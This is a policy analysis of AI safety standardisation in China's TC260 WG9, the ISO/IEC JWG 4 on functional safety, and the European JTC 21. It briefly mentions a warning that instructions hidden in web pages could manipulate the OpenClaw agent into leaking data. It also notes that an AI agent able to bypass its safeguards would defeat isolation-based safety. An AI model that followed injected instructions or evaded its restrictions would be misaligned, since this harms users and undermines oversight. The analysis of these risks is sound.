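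Stakeholders disagreed about whether the standard should be mandatory. The definition of an "intelligent agent" was unclear, the technology was immature, and some worried that binding rules would hold back innovation. These objections are stronger against a mandatory standard than a voluntary one, because companies have to follow a mandatory standard even if its definitions are bad.

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) nevertheless formally approved the project, according to a late July report by 宜 (2026), *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*. The article lists the CAC as the responsible authority and China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT as the lead drafters, but gives no target date for publishing the standard. It also says the standard focuses on agents offered to the public. If that excludes agents that companies build for their own use, the scope has narrowed since April, perhaps in response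 to the critics.

A company that would prefer no standard gains little by refusing to agree, because the CAC owns the project and can proceed anyway. The company does better to argue for a narrow scope or a long transition period. It can do so in WG9, though the group does not control whether there is a standard.

### Meetings and documents since May

WG9 held its second full meeting in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. More than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attended and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). WG9 had 89 members in April, so either it had grown quickly or many guests attended.

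The third meeting took place at Zhou's laboratory on 18 July. Members discussed the agent standard and voted on moving six guidance documents to the public comment stage. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026), a news digest on the Chinese portal Sina, lists their subjects as the use of AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government. It presents the vote as a success but gives no vote count. Guidance documents need less agreement than standards with full requirements, so six of them represent less work than six such standards would.

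Much of this sector work started before WG9 existed, and WG9 seems to have taken it over. In January 2026 the TC260 secretariat circulated a draft of general principles for the secure use of AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). Its listed drafters include specialist centres for broadcasting, education, health and emergency management, as well as two large state banks, which together match five of the six sectors in the July vote. CNCERT also took part, and the name of its WG9 vice-chair, Zhang Zhen, appears among the individual drafters.

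TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September. The new version extends the framework to the whole chain from data and algorithms to applications and suppliers, and puts more emphasis on matching safeguards to the level of risk, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes an assessment system in which companies test themselves, third parties check the results and regulators carry out spot checks. The tests would change as the technology develops.

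新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which announces TC260's main AI safety document, does not mention WG9, although a dedicated safety group might be expected to write such a document. It reports that TC260 organised the work under the CAC's guidance, and names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the participants. Members of WG9 may have contributed through the unnamed research institutes and companies, but the work apparently stayed with the organisations closest to the regulator.

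### More projects or faster projects

WG9 was less than nine months old in early December 2026, and none of the projects that began under it is known to have produced a published standard. Its pace can so far be judged only from plans and intermediate steps:

| Document | Starting point | Latest or planned step | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First national AI security standards | Public drafts, 2024 | Final versions, 2025 | Under two years, without the earlier drafting |
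| Framework, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 53 weeks |
| Framework, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 | 52 weeks |
| Sector guidance | Draft general principles, January 2026 | Vote on public comment, 18 July 2026 | About six months |
| Standard on human-like services | Discussion in WG9, 31 March 2026 | Approval for publication, April 2027 (planned) | 12 to 13 months |
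| Standard on agent applications | Discussion in WG9, 31 March 2026 | Formal approval of the project, July 2026 | About four months, before the project's clock starts |

The standard on human-like services is the best evidence for a faster pace. If it meets its target, it will go from proposal to approved text in little more than a year. The first AI security standards may have taken that long just to go from a public draft to a final one. The human-like services standard would also take about a third of the 36 months ISO allows, although a national committee does not have to organise international ballots.

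But this compares a plan with a result, and target dates for standards are often missed. The new standard is also mandatory and accompanies a regulation already in force, so everyone has a reason to hurry while the regulator waits for the text. The 2025 standard for training data is only recommended. Separating the group's effect from the regulation's would require a recommended standard of similar difficulty that WG9 handled from start to finish. The proposed standards on code generation and training corpora would be suitable.

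The framework provides a cleaner comparison. Its versions appeared about a year apart both before and after the creation of WG9. TC260 released versions 2.0 and 3.0 during the annual cybersecurity week, so the date of that event probably determines when new versions appear.

TC260 also had a fast procedure before WG9 existed. Its secretariat can issue practice guides on current events and policies without the full national standard process. It published a draft guide on consumer cameras in March 2026 and later based a proposed standard on it in another working group. If TC260 needs a document within weeks, the secretariat can probably deliver it sooner than any working group.

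There is somewhat better evidence that the number of projects has grown. WG9 discussed 13 new proposals and drafts in March and 16 proposed standards in May, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of project. The 90-page report recommends another eight standards on agents, six of them within the next one to two years. But part of the apparent growth is work that moved from earlier arrangements, namely the three drafts already out for comment, the sector guidance and some of the work on agents.

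WG9 may save time by meeting often. It held three full meetings in less than four months, and at the July meeting members could vote to advance drafts without waiting for another Standards Week. This would be a real gain if SWG-ETS, which also covers quantum computing and other subjects, met less often. The meetings also suggest that WG9 is more than ceremonial. But frequent meetings speed up the work only if drafts improve between them, and more projects will compete for the same experts' time.

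### OpenClaw, rival committees and the regulator

TC260 created WG9 amid public alarm about OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China. On 5 February MIIT warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in certain versions. In mid-March CNCERT warned that instructions hidden in web pages could manipulate the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew more than a million views on one social network. TC260 announced WG9 on 20 March, 43 days after the first warning.

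Despite the timing, OpenClaw explains the attention to agents better than it explains the creation of the group. A national standard for agent security and an industry standard for the protocol that connects models to tools were already in development. The 90-page report on agents probably was too, since TC260 scheduled the release of a report on that subject for 31 March. AI Safety in China expected the episode to speed up this work. Most of WG9's first projects are unrelated to agents. TC260's direct response to OpenClaw was a draft practice guide on installing, configuring and removing it, which did not require a new working group.

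Competition with other committees is a less visible motive. MIIT has its own AI standardisation committee, MIIT/TC01, and leads on national planning. It is listed first, ahead of the CAC, as an author of MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which sets the direction for AI standards in general. A group with AI safety in its name strengthens TC260's claim to the subject. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC already used TC260 to keep its influence over AI while it was issuing few new binding rules.

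However, the people involved do not look much like rivals. A vice-chair of WG9 comes from MIIT's own think tank, and China Mobile prepared for the agent standard by working in both TC260 and MIIT/TC01, among other bodies. This fits better with an attempt to settle differences between ministries inside a single group than with an attempt to keep the industry ministry out. Settling differences this way might slow the drafting but make later objections less likely.

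SAC's AI subcommittee is another possible rival. It has seven working groups and shares the number SC 42 with the international subcommittee of ISO and IEC. SESEC's *SACSC42 2nd Standards Week 2025* (2026) describes a shift in its priorities towards applications that bring industry measurable benefits, which leaves more of the safety work to TC260. The division is less clear internationally. In November, *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (王 and 曹, 2026) reported that China was working with other countries on an ISO and IEC guide to the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the poisoning of models. China has 155 expert registrations in the international SC 42 and takes part in all of its working groups.

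In the same week that WG9 first met, TC260 also set up a study group to follow international cybersecurity standards and promote Chinese proposals. This is consistent with competition over who represents China on AI safety, but it could equally be a division of labour between AI and cybersecurity. A founding document that mentioned SC 42 or MIIT/TC01 would be much stronger evidence of competition, but the scope in the call for members mentions neither.

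The CAC's need for standards explains more of what WG9 does. The regulator proposed the agent standard and planned the one on human-like services to accompany its own rules, and one of its deputy directors heads TC260. It released its draft rules on human-like services three months before WG9 was set up, as one would expect if regulation had prompted the group. The main problem with this explanation is that WG9's written scope cites no regulation and covers far more than two mandatory standards. TC260 could also have given both projects to SWG-ETS, as it had with most earlier work on AI.

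Overload might explain why TC260 created WG9 instead of leaving AI with SWG-ETS, which was handling AI alongside unrelated technologies when two urgent projects arrived. But under that arrangement TC260 had already produced two versions of the framework, a plan for standards and several finished standards, and there is no sign that AI projects were waiting for a first draft. Demand from the regulator, the CAC, is therefore the better-supported reason, and the breadth of SWG-ETS helps explain why TC260 met that demand through a new group. If so, the projects the CAC is waiting for are the most likely to finish quickly, and WG9's recommended standards could still take as long as earlier ones.

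## The joint ISO and IEC group on functional safety and AI

Joint Working Group 4 (JWG 4) is the only dedicated AI safety group in SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. It covers functional safety, a much narrower subject than WG9's. SC 42 had already worked on functional safety in a general group for three years, which allows a rough comparison of the pace under the two arrangements.

### Why learned models do not fit

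The IEC subcommittee SC 65A specialises in functional safety. The basic standard in this field is the IEC 61508 series, which applies to all kinds of industry and covers both hardware and software. Engineers who follow it identify the hazards of a machine and add safety functions that bring the machine to a safe state or keep it there, such as an emergency stop on a robot arm. They must then show that each function is dependable enough for the risk it controls.

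Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail at random. Software does not wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes and recur whenever the same conditions do. The standard therefore requires a disciplined development process, in which developers specify what the software must do and verify that it does.

A neural network that detects people near a robot arm has no complete specification, because nobody can describe in advance every image that shows a person. It learns from examples instead, and tests cover only a fraction of the possible images. Its performance may also drift as the factory changes, and if it keeps learning, it will differ from the version engineers tested. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur et al., 2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, notes that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system, scales badly and often cannot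 handle properties that depend on meaning, such as whether an image shows a person.

Some functional safety standards forbid AI, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, SC 42's technical report on functional safety and AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the report word for word as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

### Three uses of AI and how the report classifies them

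TR 5469 covers three ways in which AI and safety functions can meet:

- AI works inside the safety function. For example, a camera system recognises a person and stops the robot.
- A conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls. An AI system might plan the robot's movements while a simple sensor cuts the power if anyone comes too close.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function, for instance to generate the code for an emergency stop.

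The report then suggests a classification with two scales. The first, the usage level, describes how closely the AI is tied to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions, such as a diagnostic tool |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions |
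| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it |

The second scale sorts technology into three classes by how well engineers can assure it. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. No such methods are known for Class III. A single product can contain more than one class. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

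At levels A1 to C, Class I technology can follow existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no adequate solution. These levels allow only AI that has finished learning before use. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, and the AI may keep learning during use. A manufacturer can therefore use a model that nobody fully understands, as long as it cannot affect the safety function.

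*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) described three designs from the draft report that make Class II technology easier to accept. A simpler non-AI system can take over when a monitor detects unsafe conditions. A supervisor can restrict the AI to actions known to be safe, such as movements below a certain speed. If neither is possible, several models can vote on the output. Voting helps only if the models do not all make the same mistake, so the draft recommended different teams, training data and hardware.

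As a technical report, TR 5469 gives manufacturers nothing to comply with. The next project was meant to supply the requirements.

### From the trustworthiness group to JWG 4

SC 42 first met in April 2018 and now has five ordinary working groups, for foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and computational approaches. WG 3, the trustworthiness group, dates from October 2018. Its convenor, David Filip of Ireland, had led the study group that preceded it and has been reappointed until the end of 2027. Functional safety became part of WG 3's programme in 2020.

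| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | SC 42 approves TR 5469 as a WG 3 project |
| April–May 2021 | SC 42 decides to invite comments from SC 65A |
| November 2022 | The report is at the draft stage, with publication expected in summer 2023 |
| April 2023 | SC 42 approves JWG 4, subject to SC 65A's agreement, and a ballot on a requirements project |
| October–December 2023 | National bodies vote on the final draft of the report |
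| January 2024 | ISO and IEC publish the report |
| May 2024 | Three projects replace the single requirements project, TS 22440 |
| April 2026 | Voting and comments close on the committee draft of TS 22440 Part 3 |

JWG 4 did not write the report. The draft of 22 September 2023 still listed WG 3 as the responsible group (ISO/IEC, 2023), and the published foreword names only SC 42. The report took almost 45 months from approval to publication. iTeh's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives a due date of 9 June 2023, which SC 42 missed by seven months.

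There is little sign that WG 3's workload caused the delay. The text had reached the draft stage by November 2022, but the eight-week vote recorded in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) did not begin until October 2023. An overloaded group would more likely have been late with the first draft.

The requirements project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification. It began as a single document and had reached a working draft when SC 42 deleted it from its programme on 6 May 2024. On the same day it registered three parts:

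- Part 1 contains the requirements. Germany began work on a national edition in February 2025.
- Part 2 contains guidance on the same subjects, and the German edition began at the same time.
- Part 3 contains examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 10 April 2026 in the IEC's records and a day later in ISO's, according to ISS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and its ISO counterpart, both from the Serbian standards institute.

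ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) scheduled committee draft and final draft ballots for the whole series within 12 months of September 2025, so Parts 1 and 2 have probably reached at least the same stage as Part 3. It scheduled publication within 36 months, and no part is known to have been published by early December 2026. After publication, JWG 4 plans to discuss a second edition, possibly as a full international standard.

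The reason for the split is not public, but the split lets JWG 4 update examples as the technology changes without reopening the requirements.

### Why SC 42 and SC 65A share the group

The official reason for a joint group is to combine expertise. The British Standards Institution's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 describes JWG 4 as bringing together the AI community of SC 42 and the functional safety specialists of SC 65A.

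But SC 42 already had access to those specialists. Egawa and Mariani reported that WG 3 developed TR 5469 in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508, including a task force on AI. Through JWG 4, the specialists' committee gained a say in approving the text. That mattered little for a report that only offered information, but it matters much more for requirements, because Part 1 is for use with existing functional safety standards, and a manufacturer could not follow both if they conflicted.

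A joint group reduces the risk of rival documents, although neither committee is known to have given that as a reason for creating one. A new group in either committee alone would not have solved this problem. If SC 42 had written the requirements alone, SC 65A could later have put different ones into IEC 61508. SC 65A could have written them itself, but SC 42 leads JTC 1's work on AI, and TR 5469 already relied on SC 42's terminology.

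The original proposal doesn't mention a regulator either. BSI's *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, the version that went to SC 65A, argues that existing standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes the technology hard for industries to adopt. It also points out that ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles, had already drawn on TR 5469. Manufacturers therefore had a commercial reason to want the specification.

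SC 42 also uses joint groups routinely. By September 2025 it had more joint groups than ordinary working groups, with partners in software testing, health, language, conformity assessment and finance. Creating JWG 4 was therefore a normal way of working with another committee, and it is weak evidence of how much priority SC 42 gives to safety.

SC 42 administers the group, and its convenor is Riccardo Mariani, nominated by Italy. He had presented the draft report with Takashi Egawa in 2022, so the new group had some continuity with the old project. The November 2024 officer list includes convenors from the partner committees for the groups on testing and language, but none from SC 65A for JWG 4.

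### What a second committee adds to the delay

SC 42, SC 65A and JTC 21, the European AI committee, vote on TS 22440 in a joint ballot. The closing dates for Part 3 are one day apart, which suggests the votes run in parallel and extra committees add little waiting time at this stage.

Having two parent committees adds work before and after the vote. JWG 4 has to answer comments from people with different training and priorities. An AI researcher may object that a requirement rules out useful models, while a functional safety engineer may object that it allows models that nobody can verify. Approval also becomes harder if each committee counts its votes separately. If 30 countries voted in SC 65A, eleven negative votes there would stop the specification, even if every member of SC 42 supported it.

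The same disagreement can arise within a country. Germany's functional safety committee is responsible for the German editions of Parts 1 and 2, while in Britain the proposal for Part 2 went to the AI committee. If a country's two committees disagree, it could vote yes in SC 42 and no in SC 65A.

In 2026, ISO's technical management board tried to prevent such problems with a resolution on joint working groups. According to a translation by the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), the resolution pools the participating members (P-members) of all the committees involved and gives each country one vote. Each national body must reconcile the views of its own committees and submit a single position, and the committee chairs decide jointly how to proceed after an enquiry vote. This should make joint projects easier to approve, but SC 65A belongs to the IEC, so a resolution by ISO's board may not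 change how votes on JWG 4's texts are counted.

Setting up the joint project also took time. Just over a year passed between SC 42's decision to ballot the requirements and the registration of the three parts. BSI also circulated a separate proposal for Part 3, even though that part's scope had not changed from the original document.

### Comparing the pace

Comparing the report's 45 months directly with the time TS 22440 takes would be misleading. A specification needs more agreement than a report, and TS 22440 also has three parts and more committees to satisfy. But TS 22440 could build on TR 5469, which had already worked out the classification and collected verification methods. WG 3 had to write most of the report during the pandemic, when SC 42's plenary meetings were online.

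SC 42 has also grown. In December 2020, it had 31 participating members and 22 standards under development, according to ISO. By September 2025, it had 49 members and 61 active projects. More countries now comment on each draft, and the committee has to find experts for more projects.

Two of WG 3's own technical specifications make a better comparison. Their approval dates are not all available, so the times in the table start from the meeting at which SC 42 agreed to ballot each proposal, somewhat before approval.

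| Specification | Group | Decision to ballot | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 6254, explainability | WG 3 | October 2020 | Published between October 2024 and September 2025 | 4 to 5 years |
| TS 12791, unwanted bias | WG 3 | October 2021 | Published between October 2024 and September 2025 | 3 to 4 years |
| TS 22440, functional safety | JWG 4 | April 2023 | Part 3 completed committee draft comments in April 2026 | 3 years to this step |

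JWG 4 has not been clearly faster. It would have to publish by April 2027 to take no more than four years. If it publishes by April 2028, its time will fall within the range for the explainability specification. A similar time would be respectable, since JWG 4 also has to write three documents and satisfy SC 65A, but it would not show that a dedicated group saves time.

By early December 2026, 43 months had passed since the decision to ballot TS 22440, but only 31 months since the registration of its current parts. A comparison that used the later date would omit a year of work, including the first working draft.

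Delays are also common elsewhere in SC 42. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that the committee gave five projects more time at a single meeting. These projects included a WG 3 standard on the quality of AI systems and documents from the joint groups on testing and health, so joint groups' work can be delayed too.

### Risks outside the mandate

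JWG 4 deals with equipment that can injure people or damage property or the environment. TR 5469 covers risk reduction through safety functions, but not methods for using AI to make the equipment inherently safe or to inform its users. It covers attacks on a model because they could disable a safety function, and TS 22440 likewise includes security only where it affects safety.

Both documents apply to all types of AI and do not exclude general-purpose models by name, so a language model that controls a robot falls within their scope. The same model usually falls outside their scope when it answers questions on a website, because there is no equipment to stop or return to a safe state.

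Functional safety covers misuse only in a limited sense. Engineers consider reasonably foreseeable misuse of a machine, such as a worker reaching past a guard. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack presents a different problem, because the system may be working as designed while its user causes the harm.

Loss of control is even harder to fit into this framework. A supervisor or backup system works if engineers know which actions are safe and the AI cannot interfere with the safeguard. Isolation at usage level D depends on the AI being unable to interfere, so an AI agent that could bypass its restrictions would no longer qualify for that level. However, TR 5469 contains no method for assessing whether a model would try to bypass them.

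SC 42 handles some of these subjects outside JWG 4. It has started projects on the controllability of AI systems, human oversight, incident reporting and the risks of generative AI. Singapore's 2026 proposal for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is part of a separate testing series. JWG 4's timetable for October 2024 contained only the three parts of TS 22440 and one other specification, TS 25223.

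There is no public sign that SC 42 has discussed a wider safety group. Its October 2024 resolutions created a joint group on conformity assessment and new liaisons with two committees on machinery safety, and its 2025 business plan added only a joint group on finance. Only registered users can read SC 42's working documents, so it could have discussed the idea informally without leaving a public record.

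JWG 4 seems unlikely to expand on its own initiative. According to the 2025 plan, it had no interest in new projects, although it might start studies after publishing TS 22440. Pressure to expand could instead come from JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. Participants at a January 2026 workshop identified "physical AI" (systems that perceive, reason and act in the physical world) as needing immediate standards work (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). That subject is close to JWG 4's expertise, but work on it would still leave out most harm from AI that exists only as software.

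## Two European committees: one serving the AI Act, one for AI security

No law depends on JWG 4's specification, but companies are meant to use JTC 21's standards to comply with the European Union's AI Act. JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and its delays have helped to postpone the Act's main duties. It has no general safety group and divides the subject among several working groups. ETSI, the third recognised European standards body, has a committee that works solely on AI security, and it finished a European standard while JTC 21 was still rewriting its own draft on AI security.

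### What the Commission requested

The AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or as a safety component of a product. The law sets out essential requirements, such as human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. EU product laws have worked this way since 1985. The European Commission sends a request to the standards bodies, assesses the finished text and cites it in the Official Journal. Systems that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements only after that citation.

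CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The committee's scope commits it to supporting "primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". Regulatory demand is therefore better documented as a motive for JTC 21 than for China's WG9, whose written scope mentions no law.

The formal request followed in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. It covered ten topics: risk management, data quality and governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements).

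JTC 21 spread these topics over four of its five working groups. WG 2 covers quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. WG 3 covers engineering, including datasets and bias. WG 4 is responsible for a "trustworthiness framework" that includes human oversight and robustness, and WG 5 covers cybersecurity. WG 1 advises on strategy and hosts a forum that looks for gaps and contradictions between the other groups' drafts. The forum has much to check because the groups' topics overlap. For example, if a recruitment system rejects qualified applicants because of poor training data and nobody can override it, the failure involves the work of WG 2, WG 3 and WG 4.

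The request leaves out general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for them. The Commission instead points companies to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity. Frontier risks are therefore largely outside JTC 21's legal task.

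### The missed deadlines

JTC 21's timetable slipped repeatedly:

- **April 2025.** The original deadline passed with the requested standards still in draft.
- **June 2025.** The Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final text of the Act. The Parliament's researchers give the new deadline as August 2025. A presentation by JTC 21's secretariat, which circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives it as August 2026.
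- **September 2025.** The secretariat expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.
- **October 2025.** CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the key standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026.
- **October 2026.** The Commission cited one standard, on quality management. The others were still in development.

If the second deadline was August 2025, CEN and CENELEC had about two months to finish drafts that had not yet reached public enquiry. If it was August 2026, only the quality management standard met it.

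The original deadline was ambitious too. It allowed 23 months, whereas European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the EU's rules on standards that would cut the average to four years. JTC 21's first requested standard, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared at most 38 months after the request. That is fast compared with the six-year average, although the average may count from a different starting point. The standard was late because the Commission had set a much shorter deadline than normal.

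### Why the drafts were late

The secretariat's presentation gives three reasons for the delay: the standards are complex and the first of their kind, building consensus among many interests takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs for a JTC 21 task group. Around 200 people had registered for the meeting, but a committee can have too many people commenting and still lack people who can write a testable requirement for a dataset. The group working on datasets was still asking for contributions that December.

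A committee's size adds to its work. The first draft of the trustworthiness framework drew more than 2,000 comments from national standards bodies, according to ETUC's February 2025 edition. Discussing each one for five minutes would have taken 167 hours. WG 4 cut the list drastically and met every week to deal with the rest. WG 2 later had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider decisions on the risk management draft. That project had also lost an experienced leader, Renaud di Francesco, who died at the end of 2024.

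The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's existing standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because the two differ in purpose and in how they define risk. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people. For example, a bank could manage its own risks from a lending model very well and still treat applicants unfairly. This mismatch limited how much drafting JTC 21 could save by reusing international texts.

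ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that in 2024 JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards, including one on risk, jointly with ISO and IEC. This gave JTC 21 control over the text and the timetable, but it had to write more itself. For logging, by contrast, it chose to let SC 42 lead and to follow the international ballots.

Legal review added another round of work. The Commission described its part in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards, as the European Commission explained. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Their checklist required, among other things, that:

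- requirements be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices;
- tests be reproducible and able to show compliance objectively;
- requirements concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

This test is hard to meet for a subject such as human oversight. "The operator must be suitably trained" fails the last condition. "The system must stop within one second of a command" meets it but covers only a small part of oversight.

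The review also came late, 21 months after the request and two months before the deadline. The Commission had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21 and argued that their continuous presence helped to catch problems early. But after WG 5 finished coordinating its cybersecurity draft with the other groups in autumn 2025, the Commission identified so many necessary improvements that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

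The Commission's timing also contributed. It sent the request 14 months before the Act's final text appeared in July 2024, so the experts spent more than half of the original period drafting standards for a law that could still change.

There is less evidence about the effect of commercial conflict than about the effects of the legal review and the shortage of experienced drafters. Companies with rival proposals may have fought a war of attrition, but CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential, so outsiders cannot compare companies' positions with the time each draft took.

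### The emergency measures of October 2025

By September 2025, JTC 21's secretariat had shortened administrative steps and added staff time. The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, then intervened directly.

On 30 September the boards froze new projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. According to ETUC's November 2025 edition, a working group could start such a project only after it had dealt with the public enquiry comments on the requested standards. The freeze was meant to free experts' time, but experts interested in a frozen subject would not necessarily have moved to risk management.

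Two further measures followed at the boards' meeting of 14–16 October:

1. The boards asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The responsible working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments.
2. Each draft would go to public enquiry as usual. If the vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the text directly, without the formal vote that normally follows.

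Skipping the formal vote saves a few weeks, but it also delays corrections to the text. Normally a working group uses the enquiry comments to improve the text before members vote on it again. Under the new arrangement, the committee would deal with those comments in the next version of the standard, which it would begin preparing immediately after publication, according to CEN and CENELEC (2025). A national body that spotted a flaw but supported the standard overall would have to vote against it or wait for the next version.

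At the November meeting in Copenhagen, JTC 21 presented a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The Commission also promised to assess every requested standard before its public enquiry instead of waiting for the finished text. The earlier assessment was probably the most useful change for dealing with the legal problems, since a rejection after publication would have caused a much longer delay.

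MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people involved opposed the decision. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported warnings from committee members that the fast track could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. JTC 21's chair, convenors and project leaders prepared an implementation plan to address the concerns.

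The reply is only partly convincing. Anyone can comment in a public enquiry, but only national standards bodies can vote. Consumer groups and unions have most of their influence earlier, when their experts sit in the working group and can argue over wording. A small drafting group of people who are already active also favours organisations that can pay someone to attend every week. But under the earlier procedure, more than 2,000 comments had accumulated on one draft, and there was little sign that another year of it would have produced better standards.

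### Results by late 2026

The drafting groups contributed little to the only requested standard that has succeeded so far. WG 2 agreed unanimously on the quality management text on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. The public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026, and by July Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed the standard, EN 18286, as published. The emergency measures may have shortened the last few months, but they did not shorten the drafting. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

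The other drafts fell behind the calendar. The table compares the plans in ETUC's December 2025 newsletter with what had happened by October 2026.

| Subject | Group | Plan in December 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | WG 2 | Enquiry until 22 January | Published by July, cited in October |
| Risk management | WG 2 | Finished draft by mid-December | German edition of the draft dated June; unfinished |
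| Conformity assessment | WG 2 | Enquiry by February | Unfinished |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | WG 4 | Enquiry from 23 January | Split into three parts; unfinished |
| Accuracy and robustness | WG 4 | Enquiry from 11 February | Unfinished |
| Datasets and bias | WG 3 | Working drafts by early 2026 | Unfinished |
| Cybersecurity | WG 5 | New draft before Christmas, comments until the end of January | Unfinished |

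WG 2 had set aside a catalogue of risks to get the main risk management text out sooner, yet the German edition in *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, is dated six months after the target for the draft. DIN now marks that edition as withdrawn and gives no reason.

The measures had some effect. In December 2025, ETUC reported that work on the trustworthiness standards was speeding up significantly, with two internal ballots about to start. But by July 2026, JTC 21 had split its single document on logging, transparency and human oversight into separate parts. This may let the easier parts finish first, much as JWG 4's split lets it revise examples separately, but more documents now have to go through the procedure. By early December 2026, with most of the fourth quarter gone, JTC 21 was very unlikely to meet the boards' target for the whole set.

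No one can know how late the drafts would have been without the measures, but the difference between quality management and the rest suggests that the difficulty lies in unsettled science. Companies have decades of experience with quality management systems, which mostly specify procedures and records. There is much less agreement on how to measure bias or how robust a model should be, and a small drafting group cannot do the missing research.

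### How the delay changed the law

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting them once standards and other support tools were available, but no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. On 29 May 2026 the Council and the Parliament adopted an amended version, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which lists the late standards as one reason for the postponement. The duties now apply to the main list of high-risk uses, such as employment and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They apply to AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

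Under the Commission's original proposal, a company that disliked the duties would have gained from every month the standards were delayed, until the latest dates arrived. That company might also have had experts on the committee that was running late. The final law's fixed dates remove most of this incentive to delay, although companies have now seen that legislators can move the dates when standards are missing.

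The deadlines in the request also carried no direct penalty. Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that such a threat should encourage agreement. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to write any at that stage and might issue guidance instead. Its October 2026 proposal would clarify when it can use common specifications and set clearer deadlines for requested standards, which might make the threat more credible.

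### Company experts, civil society and unions

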